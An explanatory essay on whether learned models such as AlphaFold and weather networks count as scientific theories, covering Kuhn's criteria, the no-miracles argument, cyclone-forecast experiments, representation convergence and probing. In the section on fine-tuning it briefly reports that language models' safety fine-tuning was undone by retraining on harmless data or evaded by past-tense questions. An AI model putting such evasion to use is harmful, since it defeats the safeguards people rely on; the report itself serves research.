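# Should learned models be judged as scientific theories of their domains?

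## What is a scientific theory, and what does a trained network contain?

A scientific theory is a set of claims about a domain that people can state, draw consequences from and test against data other than the data that suggested them. Newtonian mechanics, evolution by natural selection and plate tectonics are standard examples. A learned model is a neural network or other program whose behaviour comes from fitting data, unlike an older kind of scientific program, which had known laws written into it. Learned models now forecast weather, interpret medical images and predict the properties of materials. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that they often do so without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured. AlphaFold 2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and a public database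 holds such predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Whether a network of this kind holds a theory of its domain that people could extract and check depends on what a theory is and on what the network contains after training.

### Sentences or models

Philosophers disagree about what theories consist of. On the syntactic view, which grew mainly out of the Vienna Circle, a theory is a set of sentences. Laws and axioms form the core, and further sentences tie their terms to measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Structure of Scientific Theories* (2015) illustrates this with the gas law PV = nRT. The equation becomes a claim about gases only when somebody adds that V is the measured volume of a container and T is the reading of a calibrated thermometer. A physicist can then deduce that heating a sealed, rigid container will raise the pressure, and test that prediction.

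On the semantic view, a theory is a family of mathematical models. If a capsule is drifting in space, for example, three numbers give its position, three its velocity and three its acceleration. Each possible state is therefore a point in a nine-dimensional space, and Newton's laws determine which paths through that space the capsule can follow. The theory is the family of such structures, whatever notation people use for them. In the philosopher Ronald Giere's account, a scientist uses a model to represent some part of the world for some purpose, and judges the two to be similar in the respects that matter. On a third, pragmatic view, a theory also includes the skills, standards and worked examples that scientists pass on along with the mathematics.

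Nobody can read a network's parameters as sentences, so on the syntactic view a network is at best something from which a person might derive a theory. The semantic view suits networks better, because a network is a mathematical object and may resemble its domain. It also avoids a problem with the syntactic view. If a theory is its sentences, then rewriting "if p then q" as "not p, or q" produces a new theory, even though the two are logically equivalent. Similarly, swapping two units in the same layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but none of the predictions. Even on the semantic view, somebody has to state in which respects the network resembles the world before anybody can test the resemblance.

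### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out from astronomical records that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He also found that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its average distance a from the Sun, so T² = ka³ with the same k for every planet. An astronomer can use these rules to compute where Mars will be next year.

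Isaac Newton's law of gravitation (1687) covers any two masses. They attract each other with a force F = GMm/r², where M and m are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's third rule follows from it, and for a circular orbit the derivation is short. The Sun's pull supplies the force that keeps the planet on its circle, so GMm/r² = mv²/r. The planet travels 2πr in one period, so v = 2πr/T. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

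T² = (4π²/GM) r³

Kepler could only estimate k from the data. In Newton's account, k is 4π²/GM, where M is the mass of the body being orbited, such as the Sun. Astronomers can therefore calculate a planet's mass from the size and period of a moon's orbit. Newton's law of gravitation also explains the tides and the path of a cannonball. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 astronomers used the law to trace this to the pull of Neptune, which nobody had yet identified as a planet, an inference they could not have made from Kepler's rules.

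Kepler's ellipses are a phenomenological model. By the common definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* traces to Alisa Bokulich, such a model represents only the observable properties of its target and postulates no hidden mechanism. Ernan McMullin's stricter definition requires phenomenological models to be independent of theory. That seems too strong, because physicists who model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid borrow surface tension from one theory and electric charge from another, although neither theory yields the model. A phenomenological model may also be a step toward a theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists Kepler's laws with those of Boyle, Hooke and Ohm as regularities that scientists discovered before they understood them.

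In philosophy, an instrument is something people use to get right answers without committing to whether its workings correspond to anything in the world. For example, someone who offers a printed table of planetary positions claims only that its entries will match what the telescope shows, whereas offering an ellipse as a model means claiming that the planet follows that path. People can use Newton's law as an instrument too, so the word describes a way of using a thing as much as the thing itself.

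Learned models look more like Kepler's ellipses than like Newton's law, according to Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*. Their builders start from measurements, choose a mathematical form for convenience, adjust it to the data without guidance from a theory of the domain, and use the result mainly to predict. The contrast case is the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered (or dead) fractions:

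dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI, dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate of infection and γ the rate of removal by recovery or death. Every symbol has a biological meaning before the model is fitted to data, and fitting only determines the values of the two rates. A team that knew no immunology could train a network on daily case counts and predict the same epidemic.

Termine and colleagues acknowledge that most philosophers who have written on the subject disagree with them and hold that theory enters even the building of a learned model. They also grant that scientists need domain knowledge to use one. More importantly, their argument concerns how people build these models, so it doesn't settle what a network contains after training. Fitting might produce internal quantities that behave just as β and γ do, even though nobody put them there.

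### Kuhn's five marks of a good theory

Accuracy alone is rarely enough to choose between theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn named five characteristics of a good theory. The last column of the table below gives one way to test a network for each.

| Mark | What Kuhn meant | A test on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Consequences of the theory agree with existing observations | Compare predictions with measurements kept out of training |
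| Consistency | The theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories | Describe one situation in two coordinate systems and see whether the answers match; check them against conservation of energy |
| Scope | Consequences reach far beyond what the theory was first meant to explain | Run an out-of-distribution test, on cases unlike those in training: train on planets, test on projectiles |
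| Simplicity | The theory brings order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated | Look for a short formula or program that reproduces the predictions |
| Fruitfulness | The theory discloses new phenomena or unnoticed relationships | See whether the network leads people to a finding that experiment then confirms |

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines several of these marks quantitatively. The accuracy of an explanation E is P(x_T | E), the probability it assigns to the data its makers used to fit it. Its fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability it assigns to data they did not yet have. Its simplicity can be measured by its length in bits or by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

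Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote these measures for the explanations researchers give of networks. Fruitfulness is harder to apply when the network itself is treated as an explanation of planets or proteins. By fruitfulness, Kuhn meant the disclosure of new phenomena. Success on new data can be a much weaker achievement, especially if those data come from the same source as the training data. For example, a smooth curve fitted to Mars's position on every other night will accurately predict its position on the nights in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also borrow from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily modify it to fit contrary evidence. Large networks do badly by this standard, since further training will usually fit them to whatever data come next.

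Kuhn warned that the marks are imprecise and that they conflict. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain falling stones and water pumps. Copernicus's system was simpler only in that it needed one circle per planet, against Ptolemy's two, to account for the broad features of planetary motion. Computing a planet's position took about the same work in both systems. Simplicity is ambiguous for networks too, since a network may give an answer in a fraction of a second and still have billions of parameters. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, resolve the ambiguity for their own purposes by asking for conceptual simplicity, meaning few independent assumptions.

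People also disagree about how well these criteria indicate truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat them as reliable signs of it. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the terms "virtues" and "values" because they make the criteria sound freely chosen. If the criteria were freely chosen, a short formula drawn from a network would please its readers, but its shortness would not make it more likely to be true.

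### What training does

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Simon and colleagues break a learning system down into four parts:

- an architecture f(x; θ), which turns an input x into an output by a chain of simple operations, with θ standing for all the adjustable numbers, or parameters;
- a set of data, such as past positions of a planet (x), each paired with the position on the following night (y);
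- a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the network does on those data, for example the average squared difference between y and f(x; θ);
- a learning rule, usually some form of gradient descent: θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the parameters the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. For example, suppose a network has a single parameter, f(x; θ) = θx, the only data point is x = 2, y = 6, and θ starts at 1. The prediction is 2 and the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16. The gradient is −2x(y − θx) = −16, so with η = 0.1 the new θ is 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. Training a large network repeats this step many times, on billions of parameters at once.

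The network computes many intermediate numbers between input and output, called its internal representation. The loss measures only the output, and nobody assigns these numbers a meaning. In a network that predicts planetary positions, some combination of them might track the force on the planet, or none might. Researchers call the representation a world model if it encodes the true state of the domain and how that state changes, and the network uses it to predict.

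Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record all these numbers, including every parameter and intermediate value, and that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden. But full access has not yet enabled researchers to predict much. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), relatively few theories of deep learning extrapolate reliably to distant conditions.

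A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, usually to predict what comes next, and then adapted to other tasks. The usual way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which keeps the parameters from the first round of training and continues to update them on a smaller, more specific set of data. A biologist might fine-tune a network trained on millions of protein sequences to predict which proteins tolerate heat. Because fine-tuning starts from those earlier parameters, researchers can also use it to test what the first round produced, as they have with networks trained on planetary orbits. But a change in a network's behaviour is weak evidence that its contents have changed. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which people undid the safety fine-tuning of language models by fine-tuning them again on harmless data, or evaded it by putting a question in the past tense.

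### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians argued about fitting without theory well before large networks existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that turns inputs x into responses y. The analyst wants to predict future responses or to learn how nature connects the two. In what Breiman called the data modelling culture, the analyst assumes a form for the process that produced the data, such as y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + noise, estimates the coefficients and draws conclusions from them. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the analyst treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts y well on cases held back for testing. Breiman placed 98% of statisticians in the first culture and himself in the second.

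His complaint about the first was that its conclusions are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. If the assumed form is a poor match for the process, the coefficients may mean nothing, even when they are highly statistically significant. He recommended aiming for predictive accuracy first, then trying to understand why.

Breiman acknowledged that gains in accuracy could make a model harder to interpret. He gave a single decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a forest of such trees, which vote together, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition task, the forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%. He also showed that several equally accurate models can give different accounts of the same data. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data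 from different random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

One of Breiman's own successes shows how blurred the line between the two cultures can be. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he built a decision tree that detected chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra with about 95% accuracy. The fitting procedure chose automatically among 1,500 yes-or-no questions, which Breiman had designed after researching the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum. Most of the predictive systems that King surveys 25 years later, including AlphaFold, come from the culture that Breiman estimated at 2% of statisticians, and many of them learn the kinds of features he had to design.

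### Four roles for a network

A network that predicts well may play any of four roles in a science, and each calls for different evidence.

A trained network may itself be a theory. This claim is easiest to defend on the semantic view, with the network as one of the models that resemble the world. Defenders of the claim would have to show that the network does well on Kuhn's criteria other than accuracy, and that people can draw consequences from it without running it case by case.

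A trained network may contain a theory that people can extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks hold implicit explanations of their own behaviour, because a network that generalises must have picked up some of the structure of the world behind its data. An extracted explanation has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They admit that some networks have merely memorised answers or rely on bundles of faulty shortcuts, and that the programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. Even a faithful account of the network would need testing against the domain, since the network may be wrong.

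A network used as an instrument needs only a record of reliable answers on the kind of case people use it for. A forecaster can trust it because of that record, but has no other reason to believe any particular answer.

Last, a network may be an object of study. Simon and colleagues want a "learning mechanics" that would explain training as mechanics explains the motion of bodies. Its domain would be networks, so it could succeed completely without explaining anything about proteins or planets. So far it has empirical regularities, as Kepler's laws were. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law in computation, data and network size, but nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents for realistic networks from first principles.

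## Does accurate prediction show that a network has found the right theory?

A forecaster can use a network without explaining why its predictions are accurate. One long-standing philosophical explanation for the success of scientific theories is that they are roughly true. If this explanation also applies to networks, accurate prediction is evidence that a network represents its domain correctly, even when nobody can read the representation.

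### The no-miracles argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument famous in 1975. Science predicts so well, he held, that its success would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, set out the version that concerns a single theory T. Let S mean that T has predicted successfully:

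- P(S | T is approximately true) is high.
- P(S | T is not approximately true) is low.
- Therefore, P(T is approximately true | S) is high.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises leave out how common true theories are. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 candidate theories are approximately true, and that a true theory has a 0.9 probability of succeeding and a false one has a 0.1 probability. Then 9 of the 10 true theories will succeed, along with 99 of the 990 false ones. Only 9 of the 108 successful theories (8%) are true. Adding a premise that true theories are common would assume something that opponents of the argument deny.

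A repaired version of the argument, which Rowbottom and colleagues take from Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, starts from the fraction of theories in a field that succeed. People can estimate this fraction by counting. Suppose approximately true theories succeed 90% of the time and other theories succeed 10% of the time. If a fraction s of theories succeed and a fraction t are approximately true, then s = 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t), so t = (s − 0.1)/0.8. When s is 0.3, t is 0.25, and the probability that a successful theory is approximately true is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. The argument can therefore work even in a field where most theories fail.

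But the answer depends heavily on the rate at which false theories succeed, assumed here to be 0.1, and nobody can count that without already knowing which theories are false. If the rate is 0.25 and s is still 0.3, t drops to about 0.08 and the final probability to 0.23. Someone who thinks false theories often succeed can accept the historical record and still reject the conclusion.

### The version for AI

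Rowbottom and colleagues replace the theory with a predictive AI system used in science, and "approximately true" with "accurately represents its targets". The premises become that a system will probably succeed if it represents its targets accurately, and will probably fail if it doesn't. Their main example is AlphaFold 2.

Rowbottom and colleagues defend the substitution against several objections. One is that a network contains no sentences, so nothing in it can be true. They reply that accuracy is enough, since a map can be accurate without being a sentence. Another is that a model represents something only because a scientist uses it that way, as accounts like Giere's hold. They answer that, on the leading naturalistic theories of mind, brain states represent things because of their causes, structure or function, without anybody intending them to. The states of a network could represent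 things in the same way.

The remaining objection is that nobody can point to a theory inside a network. One reply is that predictions never come from a theory alone. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted where to find Neptune, he combined Newton's law with observations, an idealised model of the solar system and the Titius-Bode law, a numerical rule for the spacing of the planets. That rule is false. It puts Neptune at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but the real figure is about 30. So a successful prediction supports the accuracy of the whole combination, though parts of it may still be wrong.

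They conclude only that if the standard no-miracles argument is sound, so is the version for AI. They don't argue that either is sound, and they point out that an opponent could use the AI version to discredit the standard one. Even if the AI version is sound, it doesn't show how a network represents its domain, so it wouldn't provide a theory that people could state and test.

The AI version of the argument may also be weaker, because a network with millions of adjustable parameters can do well on test cases that resemble its training data without representing much beyond that data. It can do even better if some test cases were included in training. This raises the rate of success among inaccurate systems, and the argument depends most on that rate being low. Rowbottom and colleagues limit their discussion to cases with many successful novel predictions, which helps only if the predictions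 are novel enough that an inaccurate system would have got them wrong.

### Successful theories that proved false

Many false scientific theories have predicted well, including Ptolemy's astronomy. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a theory that light consists of waves in an ether that fills all space. Siméon Poisson objected that, if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot at the center of a round disc's shadow. François Arago looked for the spot and found it, but physicists later gave up the ether.

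Newton's law has a similar record. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers never found it. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity, accounts for the anomaly without an extra planet.

Defenders of the no-miracles argument often reply that something survived in each case. Physicists kept Fresnel's equations for how light reflects and refracts after they gave up the ether. John Worrall argued in 1989 that a theory's success is evidence that it has the right structure, meaning the relations between things, but not evidence that it is right about what those things are. Rowbottom and colleagues think that someone could make a version of this argument for networks, though they don't claim that a network's success shows that it contains accurate structure.

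### Many models, one set of data

More than one theory can fit the same data, a problem called underdetermination. In statistics, Breiman called it the Rashomon effect when many models are equally accurate, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, he got 32 distinct networks from a single set of data. If such models give incompatible accounts of the domain, at most one of them can be right, and their accuracy can't show which. But some of the differences may be superficial, as when two networks have the same units in a different order.

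A pendulum shows how the range of the data matters. The textbook formula for its period, the time it takes to swing across and back, is T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g is the strength of gravity. It gives the same period for swings of any size. The full law of motion makes wide swings slower:

T = T₀ (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

Here θ is the largest angle from the vertical, in radians. Another possible rule stops after the θ²/16 term. The table shows how much longer than T₀ the period is under each rule.

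| Largest angle | Constant period | Rule that stops at θ²/16 | Full law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10° | 0 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 90° | 0 | 15% | 18% |
| 160° | 0 | 49% | 101% |

For a pendulum one metre long, T₀ is about 2 seconds and the correction at 10° is about 0.004 seconds. If a student times ten swings with a stopwatch and is off by 0.1 seconds in total, her error is 0.01 seconds per swing, so she can't tell a constant period from the full law at that angle. At 90° the correction is 0.36 seconds, which she can easily detect. Better timing would rule out the constant period even at 10°, but the other two rules differ there by only about three parts in a million.

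A network trained on swings below 10° could match any of these rules, or a formula with no physical meaning, and score equally well on new swings below 10°. If the training data included pendulums of different lengths, its success would still be evidence that it had captured how the period depends on length. Rowbottom and colleagues make a similar point about the simple pendulum model, which describes a real clock inaccurately but correctly predicts whether a change in length or gravity raises or lowers the period.

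### Forecasting cyclones without the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on FourCastNet, a network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model, and covered 1979 to 2015.

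The researchers made five versions of the training data. From one they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they removed the same amount at random from another version but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version from different random starting points and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, defined as storms with pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5.

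| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, strong storms kept | About the same |
| No Category 3–5 storms anywhere in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| None in the North Atlantic | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

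For example, the researchers ran 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee (2023) with each version, from slightly different starting conditions. In nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions, Lee reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. People relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

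These networks, though, were about as accurate as the others at forecasting global weather, the paths of cyclones and the development of weaker cyclones. The usual measures of accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer one network over another.

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy in a different way, and including them didn't help the networks predict strong tropical storms. Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did, which suggests that the networks had learned something about these storms that wasn't tied to one place.

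Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a physical relation that holds in cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull from the difference in pressure, where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre and g is gravity. The right side is the outward push from the wind V as it circles the centre, plus the effect of the Earth's rotation, f. The storms in the ERA5 data satisfy this equation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts didn't, even those from networks trained on all the data. These networks predicted the strength of Category 5 storms fairly well but got a basic relation between wind and pressure wrong, a combination that should be unlikely if the no-miracles argument is right.

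The experiment covered one type of network, FourCastNet, and one type of extreme weather. Training each network took about seven days on four processors, and the researchers chose FourCastNet partly because newer systems require much more computation to train. They expected other weather networks to fail similarly because those networks learn in the same way, but they didn't test this.

### Later results on extreme weather

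In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, almost double the local maximum of 33 in the training data. Two neural networks, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast's forecast depended on heavy rain from similar storms elsewhere, rather than on extrapolation from weaker rain. They capped the rainfall from those storms at 30 millimetres, left the Dubai data unchanged, and fine-tuned GraphCast on the result. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres. GraphCast still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

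The researchers call this "translocation", meaning that the network applies what it learned from strong storms in one region to another region. This generalisation takes more than memorising each place's weather, but it falls short of what Newton's law achieved with Neptune, because GraphCast seems to have needed examples of equally heavy rain.

The newest systems forecast cyclones much better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared several networks with the European weather centre's physics-based system on 178 cyclones. A network called FGN gave better location forecasts for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, although it still underestimated peak winds. After the researchers corrected for such biases, FGN and another network, GenCast, reproduced the way that wind and pressure vary together in cyclones. FGN's training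 loss scored each variable separately, so it didn't directly reward getting that relation right. This is some evidence that not every network shares FourCastNet's failure on wind and pressure, though it is a looser test than the equation above.

Forecasts of storm strength have improved too. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Neither result settles whether networks can extrapolate, because Chalumeau and colleagues didn't withhold strong storms from training, and extra cyclone data give a network more examples to learn from.

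*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) provides some evidence against the claim that networks can never go beyond the most extreme cases they were trained on. It tested StormGen, a network that generates rainstorms, after withholding the most severe storms from training. Given the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and a general setting for extreme storms, StormGen generated many storms more extreme than any in its training data. However, generating a realistic range of storms is easier than forecasting what one particular storm will do.

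### Do different networks converge on the same representation?

The Rashomon effect would be less of a worry if many equally accurate networks represented a domain in the same way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared networks trained on images with networks trained on text, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, it found the other pictures with the most similar internal representations in the image network. It did the same for the caption in the language network, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with image models. Among 78 image models, those that could solve more tasks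 also represented images more similarly to one another.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks arrive at similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove that, in an idealised world, a network trained to tell which things occur together will make the similarity of a and b match log[P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If pictures and captions both captured every event completely, these values would be the same for both, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would arrive at the same representation.

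Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Even in the ideal case, the networks would share a record of which things occur together, which is closer to Kepler's regularities than to Newton's law. The measured overlap was also small, at most 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in lists of ten.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the claim by showing that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise the score by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which picture went with which caption, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling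 produced. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for overlap between lists of neighbours. They concluded that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which items are close together, but not in how far apart items are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the shared pattern extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each representation into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links the trees shared. More capable networks shared more links, but the similarity weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. This fits Worrall's suggestion that success is evidence of correct relations, provided the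 relations come from the world.

Networks trained on words and images may be alike only because they share human categories, since people wrote the captions to describe the pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared habits and hardware could also make networks alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation, and that similarity alone doesn't establish what a representation is about.

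Scientific networks allow a better test, because researchers can compare their predictions with physical calculations. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 networks, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Networks that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the best network. Some networks that take molecules as strings of text also had representations similar to those of networks that take the positions of atoms in space. One would expect both findings if the networks were learning real features of matter.

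But Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on materials like those in training, networks had more similar representations when they shared training data than when they shared an architecture. On large molecules unlike those in training, almost all the networks predicted badly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. On these molecules, networks with similar architectures had more similar representations. The researchers conclude that current networks are limited by their data and inductive biases and don't yet encode a universal structure of matter.

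Networks can be alike because they are right or because they share the same gaps. For example, the five FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken, even though they started from different random parameters. Agreement is better evidence that networks are right when they have different data and architectures and their predictions hold up on unfamiliar cases.

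## How can anyone tell what a network has learned about its domain?

Good predictions and agreement between networks are indirect evidence about what a network has learned. Researchers can also examine the network's internal representation directly to work out what its numbers stand for and whether the network's predictions depend on them. They usually use a probe, which tests whether the network encodes a property they have chosen, such as the energy of a gas or the colour of a piece on a board.

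### Linear probes

Let h be the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A linear probe estimates a quantity s as a weighted sum of those numbers:

ŝ = Wh + b

The tester picks the weights W and the constant b to fit examples for which she already knows s. If h held only two numbers, the best fit might be ŝ = 3h₁ − h₂ + 1, and h = (2, 1) would give 6. To choose among categories, such as noun and verb, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities, written softmax(Ah + b). The network's parameters stay fixed, and the tester scores the probe on new examples.

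A high probe score means that a weighted sum can recover the information from the network's representation. It may mean little more than that. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, probed networks that predict how simulated fluids change. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the probe's estimates of total internal energy had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, even under conditions outside the training range. But total internal energy in this simulation is 1.5 times the pressure, added up over the whole region, and pressure was one of the network's inputs. A network that merely preserved the pressure could produce the same result. A probe on the raw inputs did much worse (0.32), which suggests that the network had at least put the pressure into a form the probe could use more easily.

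### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also learn the answer by itself, using the representation only to tell one input from another. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that every "cat" might count as a verb. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

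| Probe | Real tags correct | Random tags correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally good at the real task, but the second could memorise almost anything, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers, because a linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but was more selective on the second.

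Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task in which "love" is always a noun or always a verb doesn't look like language, and that a model that only memorises solves it best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned 74% of the random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random tags.

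Researchers still use control tasks, and they fit the controls to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied language models as they reasoned in steps. A step's position alone could be enough to predict the answer, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among steps at the same position. All 50 real probes they tested this way beat the controls.

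The input may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, the score that somebody could get from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, earlier researchers had used probes to read users' age, gender, education and economic status from the language model Llama-2-Chat with 94–98% accuracy. Garg found that a classifier that saw only fragments of the conversations' text was right 92–98% of the time, so the probes' accuracy couldn't show whether the model represented its users. Probes for the locations of places around the world gave better evidence. They closed 63–77% of the gap between what the spelling of the names could predict and a perfect score.

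### Reading a board from a list of moves

Board games suit this kind of research because the true state of the game is always known. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as D3 and E3, and the network had to predict the next move. The researchers gave it no rules and no indication that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the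 four possible opening moves, the error rate on the original test games was still 0.02%.

They then tried to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but a probe with a hidden layer was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that this more flexible probe, rather than the network, had computed the board. But the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on an untrained network, which makes that less likely.

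Better evidence came from an intervention, which means changing the representation while the network is running and checking whether the output changes as it should. Li and colleagues adjusted the representation until the probe's output matched a board with one square altered, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting moves wrongly included or left out. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, so the predictions can't have come from memorized games that were similar.

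Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. A linear probe was right 99.6% of the time when discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, compared with about 75% when they were labelled black or white.

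Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on the labels it is trained to predict. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when m × t = 1, and no weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product. A linear probe for "black" can therefore fail even when the network represents both m and t plainly.

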